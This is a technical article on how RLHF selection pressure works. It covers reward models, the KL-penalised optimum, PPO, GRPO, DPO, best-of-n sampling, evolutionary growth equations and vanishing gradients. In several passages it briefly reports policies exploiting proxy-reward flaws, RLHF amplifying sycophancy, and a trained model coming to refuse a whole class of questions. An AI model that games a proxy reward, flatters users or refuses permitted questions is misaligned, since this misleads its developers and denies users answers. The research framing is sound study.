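# Failure modes of selection in RLHF: stagnation, local optima and conflicting criteria

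## What preference training selects and what sets the pressure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation. Early work in 2017 used it to train agents on Atari games. Researchers applied it to language models from 2019, and it became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Developers now use it as one part of post-training, the process that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

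A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each answer a user sees is one draw from that distribution. RLHF makes high-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely, so one can study it as selection among possible responses. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Selection pressure is how strongly a training rule, or a rule for choosing among samples, favours higher-scoring responses.

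If this kind of selection is too weak, the policy barely changes and good responses stay as rare as before. If it is too strong, the policy learns to exploit flaws in the score or settles on a passable response before sampling a better one. The selection criteria can also conflict, because people want answers that are both helpful and safe, and increasing one quality sometimes reduces the other.

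### From comparisons to a reward

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which only continues text. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a string of dated notes. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, continues the training on prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns the question-and-answer format. The resulting model is usually the reference model, from which preference training starts and against which researchers measure how far the policy has moved.

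Demonstrations are limited because someone has to write them, and qualities like politeness or harmlessness rarely come down to a single correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so the second stage collects comparisons. In a pair that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change and suggests checking a current source. The person prefers the second answer, but the pair doesn't record whether the name, the warning or the extra length decided the choice.

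InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach later models followed, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. At that size human labelling becomes a bottleneck, and AI-generated judgments can replace it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists this variant as RLAIF.

To turn verdicts into numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of A winning against B depends only on the gap between their scores:

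P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build it from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, replace the output layer with one that returns a single number, and fit it so that the formula makes the recorded verdicts likely. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. If the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31; if it scores the loser 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. The fitted score is a proxy reward, which training raises but which only approximates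 what people want.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that all responses can be scored on one scale, but a group's pooled preferences can violate that assumption even when each person's preferences are consistent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, construct a case with three people and three responses. The first person ranks the responses 3, 1, 2; the second ranks them 2, 3, 1; the third ranks them 1, 2, 3. When their votes are pooled, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the reward provides no basis for selecting among them, even though every comparison had a clear majority.

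### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the third stage adjusts the policy π to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy shifts towards responses that the reference model seldom gives. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β is the price of each nat in units of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto single high-reward answers.

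This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

The best policy, π_opt, gives each response a probability equal to its reference probability times exp(reward / β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π_opt, the objective for any policy π is β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_opt and positive otherwise, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

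Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The better one has a reference probability of 10% and a reward of 1, and the other has 90% and a reward of 0. At β = 1 the products are 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. They add up to 1.172, and the better response ends with 0.272 / 1.172, or about 23%. Other values of β give very different policies from the same reward:

| β | exp(1/β) | Optimal probability of the better response | KL from the reference model |
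|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.105 | 10.9% | 0.0005 nats |
| 1 | 2.718 | 23.2% | 0.073 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 means that people would pick the higher-reward response in about 73% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that response practically every time, even though people would pick the other one in 27% of comparisons. This happens even if the reward model has no errors, because the optimal policy weights responses exponentially by reward.

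The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero under any reward. A response that the reference model produces once in a million samples needs a reward advantage of about 13.8β over all other responses to reach a probability of one half.

### How training moves the policy

Nobody can compute π_opt directly for a real model, since Z runs over every possible response. Policy gradient methods approach it in small steps. At each step the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then changes the policy's parameters θ according to

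change in θ = learning rate × advantage × ∇ log π(y)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. The advantage measures how much better the response scored than a baseline, so training makes the response more frequent when the advantage is positive and rarer when it is negative. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each update.

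Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains another network, the value function, to predict the eventual score at each token (a word or part of a word). The advantage is the eventual score minus the predicted score. PPO also clips its updates, based on the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With a margin of 0.2, a token's gradient drops to zero for the rest of that batch if its advantage is positive and its probability has risen by more than 20%, or if its advantage is negative and its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Each new batch resets the ratio to 1, so clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how much it can change over the whole of training.

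Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

advantage of response i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of ten responses to the prompt in the example above is the better one and receives a reward of 1, while the other nine receive 0, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The better response then has an advantage of 3, and each of the others has −0.33. GRPO needs less memory than PPO, and the *RLHF Book* describes it as particularly popular for reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer in place of a reward model.

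### Best-of-n sampling

Selection can also happen without any training. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged but changes the distribution of responses users see, and the new distribution has an exact formula. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ, provided no two responses tie. For the better response in the example, this is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With n = 16 the probability is 81%, the same as training with β of about 0.27 would give.

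For the distance from the reference model, researchers have long used a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling of the number of samples adds only about 0.69 nats to the distance.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as an equality, is an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of divergence. The formula is close to the true divergence when every response is so rare that the n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. Long free-form answers tend to meet that condition, but short ones may not. The error can be large, as in the two-response example, where the true divergence is 1.42 nats at n = 16 and 2.30 nats at n = 1,000. The second figure is less than half the formula's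 value because the divergence in this example cannot exceed log 10 nats, the value for a policy that always gives the response that originally had 10% probability.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by reading the formula for the optimum backwards. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

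r(x, y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Z is as hard to compute as before. But it is the same for both responses in a comparison, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between them, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the two models' probabilities for a winner w and a loser l:

−log σ( β log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ) − β log( π(l) / π_ref(l) ) )

Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The update's weight depends on how well the policy already orders the pair. It starts at 0.5, when the policy and reference model are identical, and falls below 0.05 once the implied reward gap reaches 3.

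In theory, DPO and RLHF share an optimum, but the derivation assumes that the policy is optimal for some reward, which the DPO loss does not enforce. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with three responses. The reference model gives the first two with 50% probability each and never gives the third. In the only comparison, the first is preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second response has probability zero, regardless of where that probability goes. A policy that gives the third response 90% of the time can therefore minimize the loss, even though no one has judged that response. The RLHF objective rules out this policy because it keeps any response with zero reference probability at zero. DPO thus depends more than RLHF on comparisons that cover the responses the policy might learn to give.

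### What sets the pressure

Five settings do most of the work in practice.

- The coefficient β fixes how far from the reference model the optimum lies. Many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning tasks now turn the KL penalty off altogether, according to the *RLHF Book*. With β at zero the optimum puts all probability on the top-scoring responses, and only the other settings hold the policy back.
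- The number of samples n plays the corresponding part in best-of-n. It acts on rank alone: a response that wins by a hair gains as much as one that wins by a mile.
- The number of training steps decides how much of the way to the optimum the policy covers. Stopping early is a form of weak selection even when β is tiny, and how quickly a behaviour spreads in the meantime follows a growth equation.
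- The learning rate scales every step. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse the limit of very small rates, on the ground that RLHF typically uses small ones. In that limit only the product of learning rate and steps counts, so half the rate for twice as long gives the same policy. The setting matters for DPO too: the *RLHF Book* traces its first breakthrough models, in late 2023, to the discovery that it needed a lower learning rate.
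- The scale of the reward is the easiest one to overlook. The optimum depends on reward divided by β, so tripling every reward has the same effect as cutting β to a third. Two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still exert very different pressure.

Razin and colleagues point out that multiplying rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², and that developers commonly normalise rewards for this reason. GRPO does so automatically within each group, so multiplying all rewards by 100 leaves its advantages unchanged. This also means that β no longer sets a fixed trade-off between the original reward and the KL penalty. A group whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point has as much weight against the penalty as one whose scores differ by ten points.

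The settings can substitute for one another, so a value of β or a step count from one experiment is little guide to the pressure in another. Researchers therefore tend to describe pressure by its result, the KL divergence from the reference model, and plot expected reward or win rate over the reference model against it. This lets them compare policies from PPO and best-of-n on the same chart. They can also plot true quality there, which often rises with KL divergence for a while and then falls.

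## How selection changes the frequency of a behaviour

When training stops before the policy reaches its optimum, the finished model depends on how quickly each behaviour spread during training. A behaviour here means any trait that a response either has or lacks, such as containing a bulleted list or admitting uncertainty. How quickly a behaviour spreads depends on its reward and on how common it already is.

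### The growth equation

Suppose a policy chooses between two behaviours, A and B. A softmax policy has one parameter for each, θ_A and θ_B, and converts them into probabilities by exponentiating and dividing by the total. The frequency of A is

p = exp(θ_A) / ( exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B) )

and the frequency of B is 1 − p. The log-odds of A, log(p / (1 − p)), then equal θ_A − θ_B. They are 0 when A has a frequency of 50%, and −4.6 when it has 1%.

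Let r_A and r_B be the average rewards of the two behaviours, so that the mean reward is R = p r_A + (1 − p) r_B. Policy gradient training moves each parameter in the direction that raises R, at a speed set by the learning rate η. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive the slope for any number of behaviours: each parameter changes in proportion to the behaviour's frequency times the gap between its reward and the mean. Since r_A − R equals (1 − p)(r_A − r_B), and r_B − R equals −p(r_A − r_B), two behaviours give

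dθ_A/dt = η p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

dθ_B/dt = −η p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the growth equation:

d(log-odds of A)/dt = 2η × (r_A − r_B) × p(1 − p)

The factor p appears because training can reinforce A only when the policy produces it, and the factor 1 − p appears because A can score above average only if the policy also produces something worse.

For the same reward gap, a behaviour at a frequency of 1% gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one at 50%, because p(1 − p) is 0.0099 at 1% and 0.25 at 50%. A small change in log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the factor applies twice and the behaviour at 1% gains percentage points about 640 times more slowly.

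GRPO reduces this slowdown. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives GRPO's equation of motion for a reward of 1 or 0. If the behaviour alone decides the reward, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is √(p(1 − p)). A rare success therefore receives a large advantage, and the slowdown at a frequency of 1% shrinks from about 25 times to about 5.

### The replicator equation

Evolutionary biologists describe selection among types with the replicator equation. A type with frequency p_i and fitness f_i, in a population with mean fitness F, follows

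dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − F)

With two types, A and B, the log-odds of A grow at the constant rate f_A − f_B. If A has the advantage, its odds therefore grow by the same factor per unit of time whether A is rare or common. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares this equation with the softmax policy gradient and finds that the gradient has an extra factor of the action's own probability.

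One experiment used a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so a good learner must revive a move that it has nearly abandoned. The softmax gradient did this slowly. With a third move that always loses, the softmax gradient's shortfall against the best fixed move grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The shortfall of Hedge, an algorithm that follows the replicator equation in discrete steps, stayed constant.

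Natural policy gradient removes the extra factor. It measures the size of a step by the change in the distribution over behaviours, rather than the change in the parameters as the plain gradient does. Barzdukas and colleagues show that a softmax policy trained this way follows the replicator equation exactly. The table gives the time each method needs to bring A to 50% when A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0 and the learning rate is 1.

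| Starting frequency of A | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 32 | 6.9 |

The values are better compared within a column than across columns, because a learning rate of 1 means something different in each method. When the behaviour starts at a frequency of 0.1% instead of 1%, the plain gradient takes about nine times as long, GRPO about three times as long and the natural gradient one and a half times as long.

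Under the plain gradient, a behaviour also gains on a less common one that earns the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two keeps rising while a worse alternative remains. If two equally good behaviours start at 20% and 10%, and a bad one at 70%, the paper's equations put the good ones at 92.5% and 6.5% by the time the bad one has fallen to 1%. The ratio between the good behaviours has then risen from 2:1 to about 14:1, whereas the replicator equation would have kept it at 2:1. Rad and colleagues find a similar winner-take-all pattern for GRPO.

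*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) gives the solution of the replicator equation for constant fitness. After time t, a type's frequency is its starting frequency times exp(t × fitness), divided by the sum of these products over all types. The optimal policy for the RLHF objective has the same formula, with reward as fitness and 1/β as t. The optimum at β = 0.1 is therefore the distribution that natural selection would reach in 10 units of time, starting from the reference model.

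### The Price equation

Selection on one trait often shifts others. The Price equation, which Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses to compare learning algorithms with natural selection, covers any trait z that has a numerical value:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w is a type's relative fitness, the factor by which its frequency is multiplied, scaled so that the mean is 1. The type's frequency goes from q to wq, a change of (w − 1)q. Multiplying each type's change in frequency by its trait value and summing over all types gives the covariance. The other term covers changes in the trait within each type. Frank stresses that the equation describes change without assuming anything about its causes, so no experiment could refute it.

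Suppose a policy gives four equally likely responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and an update multiplies their probabilities by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean length rises from 250 to 267.5 words. This can happen even if the reward model does not measure length, as long as longer responses tend to score higher for some other reason.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(w_A − w_B), which has the same p(1 − p) factor as the growth equation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the optimal policy, where w is exp(r/β)/Z. In the earlier example, with the better response at 10% and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies that response's probability by 2.32 and the other's by 0.85. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (2.32 − 0.85) = 0.132, so the better response rises from 10% to 23.2%.

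When pressure is high, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a behaviour with a below-average mean reward can still spread if it produces more of the very best-scoring responses. The growth equation does not predict this, because it uses mean rewards. The useful measurement for flattery or any other flaw is therefore how often it occurs among the reference model's top-scoring responses.

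### Why reward climbs with its spread

The Price equation applies to reward because reward is a trait of a response. Under the replicator equation, the relative growth rate of a response's frequency equals its reward minus the mean reward. The covariance between this growth rate and reward is the variance of reward, so mean reward rises at a rate equal to that variance. Otwinowski and LaMont state the same result for biological fitness, where it is known as Fisher's theorem.

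GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation, and the variance divided by the standard deviation is the standard deviation. Reward should then climb at the rate

dR/dt = κη σ_R

where σ_R is the standard deviation of reward among responses to the same prompt and κη is a constant of the training set-up. With a pass-or-fail reward, σ_R is 0.5 when half the responses pass, 0.3 when 90% pass and 0.1 when 99% pass. Selection raises the mean by replacing below-average responses with above-average ones. Each replacement leaves fewer to replace, so the climb slows as training succeeds.

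### A test over 318 training runs

The AI company Reflection tested both equations on its own training runs while developing Beam, its first model with downloadable weights. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions made from the supervised fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning began. A behaviour's frequency at that point gives some indication of its final frequency, but Reflection found that the frequency can change dramatically during training.

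Its equation for behaviours is

d(log-odds)/dt ≈ 2κη × g × p(1 − p)

This is the growth equation with the reward gap g measured in standard deviations within a group, to match GRPO. Reflection measured p and g at step 0 from a few dozen groups of scored responses. It fitted the constant κη on one completed run and reused that value for the other runs.

For rewards, Reflection compared the equation's predicted gains with the gains that 318 runs achieved on separate parts of the reward, and found a correlation of 0.79. The baseline was the pass@k ceiling, the level the untrained policy can reach counting the best of k attempts. This ceiling measures the room for improvement but not how fast the policy improves, and its correlation with the gains was only 0.46. The squares of these correlations show that the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains and the ceiling alone for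 about 21%.

Reflection also forecast how often a grading model would detect particular misbehaviours. With the same κη, the behaviour equation predicted whether each would become more or less common under different reward functions. The company used these forecasts to choose filters and reward changes against unwanted habits, such as rigid response templates and unnecessary markdown. Predicting these frequencies is a harder test than predicting reward gains, because changing the reward function can reverse the sign of g. But Reflection does not report how often these forecasts were correct, so they are weaker evidence than the 318 runs.

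The high correlation in the reward result shows that runs with larger predicted gains tended to have larger real gains, but the predicted sizes could still be off by a constant factor. All the runs came from one company, and a different training recipe would need a new value of κη. Reflection's reward equation is the replicator version. For two behaviours under a plain softmax gradient, the rate would also be multiplied by 2p(1 − p).

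Other work supports the general approach. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) fits a three-phase curve to training rewards from three models and two group sizes, and the curve explains at least 91% of the variation in each case. However, this curve was fitted to rewards already observed, whereas Reflection predicted gains from measurements at the start of training.

*CriticHack* (2026) predicts how selection will change the frequency of behaviours in robots that learn from a visual reward, by reweighting the initial policy's attempts towards higher scores. In a set of 20 training runs, 11 made the robot more likely to handle the wrong object. In both GRPO runs on one drawer task, this failure became dominant and the success rate fell, as predicted.

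### Where the comparison with evolution fails

A biological population consists of many organisms, each with its own genes, whereas a language model has one set of weights and its "population" is the set of responses it might give. Training discards the sampled responses after each update and keeps only their effect on the weights. Frank shows that the equations still hold for a single set of parameters, but the variation that selection works on comes from a different source. Biologists can measure this variation in a population by comparing individuals, while in training the optimisation method supplies its equivalent. This is why the three methods in the table take such different amounts of time with the same rewards.

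Variation also arises differently in gradient training than in biological evolution. Mutations occur whether or not they help, and selection then changes how common they are, whereas a gradient update uses the rewards to calculate which way to move every parameter. In *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022) found counterparts to two other evolutionary forces in natural policy gradient with two actions. Besides the replicator term, they obtained a push away from near-certain choices, which they match to mutation, and random fluctuations, which they match to genetic drift. Both effects come from noisy updates of finite size and fade as the learning rate shrinks. Neither can replace a steady supply of new types. Otwinowski and LaMont note that selection alone introduces no new types and reduces diversity, which mutation and recombination restore in nature.

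The derivation's largest gap is that it gave each behaviour its own parameter, whereas behaviours in a language model share weights. An update can therefore change behaviours that never appeared in training. Barzdukas and colleagues built an extreme case by teaching a small model two personas. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions, although both sets contained the same questions.

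Spill-over can also help. Beam's score on a web-browsing test rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a stretch of training with no browsing tasks. The growth equation predicts neither result, because it uses a reward gap measured on the training tasks.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe selection as acting on computations inside the network, which training strengthens or weakens according to the behaviour they cause. Two computations that produce the same behaviour in training receive the same reward, even if they would act differently elsewhere. A developer who measures p and g for a visible behaviour therefore cannot tell from those measurements which computation grew stronger.

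### Three ways for growth to fail

The growth equation multiplies a reward gap by p(1 − p), and either factor can be zero. If responses with and without a behaviour receive the same reward, the behaviour stays at its starting frequency however long training lasts. In GRPO, if every response in a group receives the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Theorems on reward variance extend this result to rewards that differ only slightly.

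Selection cannot increase a behaviour that the policy no longer produces, even when the reward gap is large, and it increases a rare one very slowly. Under the plain gradient, a good response that occurs once in a million samples gains log-odds 250,000 times more slowly than one that occurs in half of them. Reflection faced a milder case when it wanted Beam to decline questions it could not answer. The initial policy rarely declined, so the company first added the behaviour through supervised examples, 66% of which were abstentions. The same problem arises when training has almost eliminated a useful behaviour, because little of it is left to select after the reward is corrected.

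When one criterion favours a behaviour and another penalises it, the two effects can cancel. Suppose that adding a warning raises a response's safety score by half a point and lowers its helpfulness score by half a point. With equal weights, the combined score doesn't change, so warnings stay as common as they were, even though each score clearly separates responses with warnings from those without. With weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, a warning raises the combined score by a tenth of a point. Warnings then spread slowly until nearly every response has one, even where it is useless.

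## Stagnation when the reward barely separates responses

Selection stops when rewards are exactly tied, as the growth equation showed. A learned reward model seldom produces exact ties, but near-ties can slow training almost to a stop. The slowdown depends on the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward for its prompt. This average weights each response by its probability under the policy, so a response the policy almost never gives hardly counts.

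### Why the gradient vanishes

For a single prompt, the gradient of expected reward is the average, over responses y drawn from the policy, of

(reward of y − mean reward) × ∇ log π(y)

The policy gradient is an average over responses of two factors multiplied together: the response's reward minus the mean reward, and the gradient of its log-probability. If nearly all likely responses score close to the mean, the first factor is almost always close to zero. The second factor cannot make up for this, because the softmax limits how much a token's log-probability changes with the network's outputs. A much better response doesn't help while it is rare, because it contributes to the average only as often as the policy produces it.

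Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a theorem. With rewards between −1 and 1, the length of a prompt's gradient is at most

6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of reward)^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the response in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs change with its parameters. A thousandfold drop in the standard deviation lowers this ceiling a hundredfold. The mean reward does not appear in the formula, so training can stall on prompts the policy answers badly as well as on those it answers well.

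Suppose a user asks for a summary and the policy almost always continues the text instead. Every continuation earns 0, and the one response in a million that is a summary earns 1. The reward's standard deviation is then 0.001, which puts the ceiling 63 times lower than for a prompt on which half the responses succeed. The growth equation gives a true gap of about 250,000 times, so the theorem understates the problem here.

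Adam, the standard optimiser for this kind of training, doesn't solve this problem for individual prompts. It rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so small gradients can still produce full-sized steps. But it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt whose gradient is a hundred times smaller than those of the other prompts in the batch still contributes a hundredth as much to the direction of the step.

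PPO doesn't help either. Its clipped objective has the same gradient as expected reward at the start of each iteration. The two gradients diverge only as the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch, and it usually doesn't move far. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because its loss raises the probability of a given response however rare it is.

### The experiments of 2023

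Razin and colleagues looked for prompts whose responses all earn nearly the same reward in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They sampled ten responses per prompt from each of two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, before any fine-tuning. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had a low mean reward with almost no spread. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the model is given a passage and a question about it. The model often continued the passage instead of answering, and all its continuations received similarly low rewards.

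When a prompt's rewards initially had a low standard deviation, PPO with Adam changed them less than it changed the rewards of other prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its mean reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, where the task is to describe a table in one sentence, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. PPO did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets with more prompts whose initial standard deviation was low.

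Poor exploration could also explain this, because a model that never samples a good answer gets a bad estimate of the gradient. To rule it out, the researchers built three classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a network to spread its guesses evenly over several labels for each example. Then they gave one label a reward of 1 and every other label a reward of −1. For some examples, the label with reward 1 was not among those the network had learned to guess, so nearly all its guesses earned −1. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum.

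In a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while the time supervised fine-tuning needs grows only as log(1/σ). Cutting σ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies 1/σ² by 100 but only doubles log(1/σ).

On NarrativeQA, PPO with default settings reached a training reward of 0.101, and the obvious adjustments lowered it. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave at most 0.053. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes responses more varied, gave at most 0.077, and a bonus for policy entropy gave at most 0.080. With supervised fine-tuning first, PPO reached 0.537. Fine-tuning with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after the full stage.

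Nearly every developer now runs supervised fine-tuning before preference training, which may have eliminated the problem. The 2023 experiments could not show whether it has, because they used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

In 2025 Razin and colleagues examined policies that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and asked how long training takes. A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow after a few steps. They proved that it can't grow quickly: when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time that expected reward needs to rise by a fixed amount is therefore at least of order

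(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

where the average runs over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. For an idealised policy with a separate parameter for each response, the exponent is −1/2, and the same drop raises the minimum about 32-fold. High variance does not guarantee fast training, because these are only lower bounds.

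Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which determines their variance. Suppose a policy gives a good, a fair and a bad response equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 ranks every pair correctly. Another that scores them 1, 0 and 0.1 ranks the bad response above the fair one, but its variance is about 300,000 times higher. With the plain gradient, the probability of the good response rises far faster under the less accurate model.

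The general theorem is that, for any starting policy, the gold reward takes arbitrarily long to rise under some perfectly accurate reward model and rises fast under some almost wholly inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to one good response and low, misordered rewards to the rest. With 100 possible responses, it ranks at most 2% of the pairs correctly. The rise under this model takes time at most of order 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the good response, so it is fast only if the policy already gives that response fairly often.

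Some reward models train a policy slowly and others quickly at almost any level of accuracy, so slow training with an accurate reward model doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the differences between its rewards.

Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another. For example, if A and B are both good responses, one reward model might give 1 to A and −1 to everything else, while another does the same for B. A policy that often produces A and almost never B learns quickly from the first model. It learns arbitrarily slowly from the second, because nearly all its responses earn −1. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces B and almost never A, even if both policies start with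 the same gold reward. A leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy alone doesn't account for this dependence on the policy.

### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model they had first fine-tuned on demonstrations. They used ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixes of pairs of the policy's own responses and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, using the gold reward to pick the winner of each pair. They made a sixth reward by shrinking the gaps between gold scores without changing their order, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

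| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
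| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was then trained for six passes over the prompts with RLOO, a policy gradient method that, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt. After one pass, a reward's initial variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in that same reward and 0.834 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy alone predicted the gain in gold reward poorly, with a correlation of −0.283 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.507 when measured on UltraFeedback pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain in gold reward, at 0.940.

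The perfectly accurate reward with small gaps between responses raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes, a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training that advantage reversed, as the gold reward under a proxy levelled off sooner and could then fall as the policy exploited the proxy's errors. Policies trained on accurate rewards also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence from the reference model.

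These correlations are based on at most seven reward functions, one of which the researchers designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Including it lowers the correlations for accuracy, which would differ with another set of reward models. The link with variance is better supported, because the theory predicts it and it appeared again with a smaller policy and with a different gold reward.

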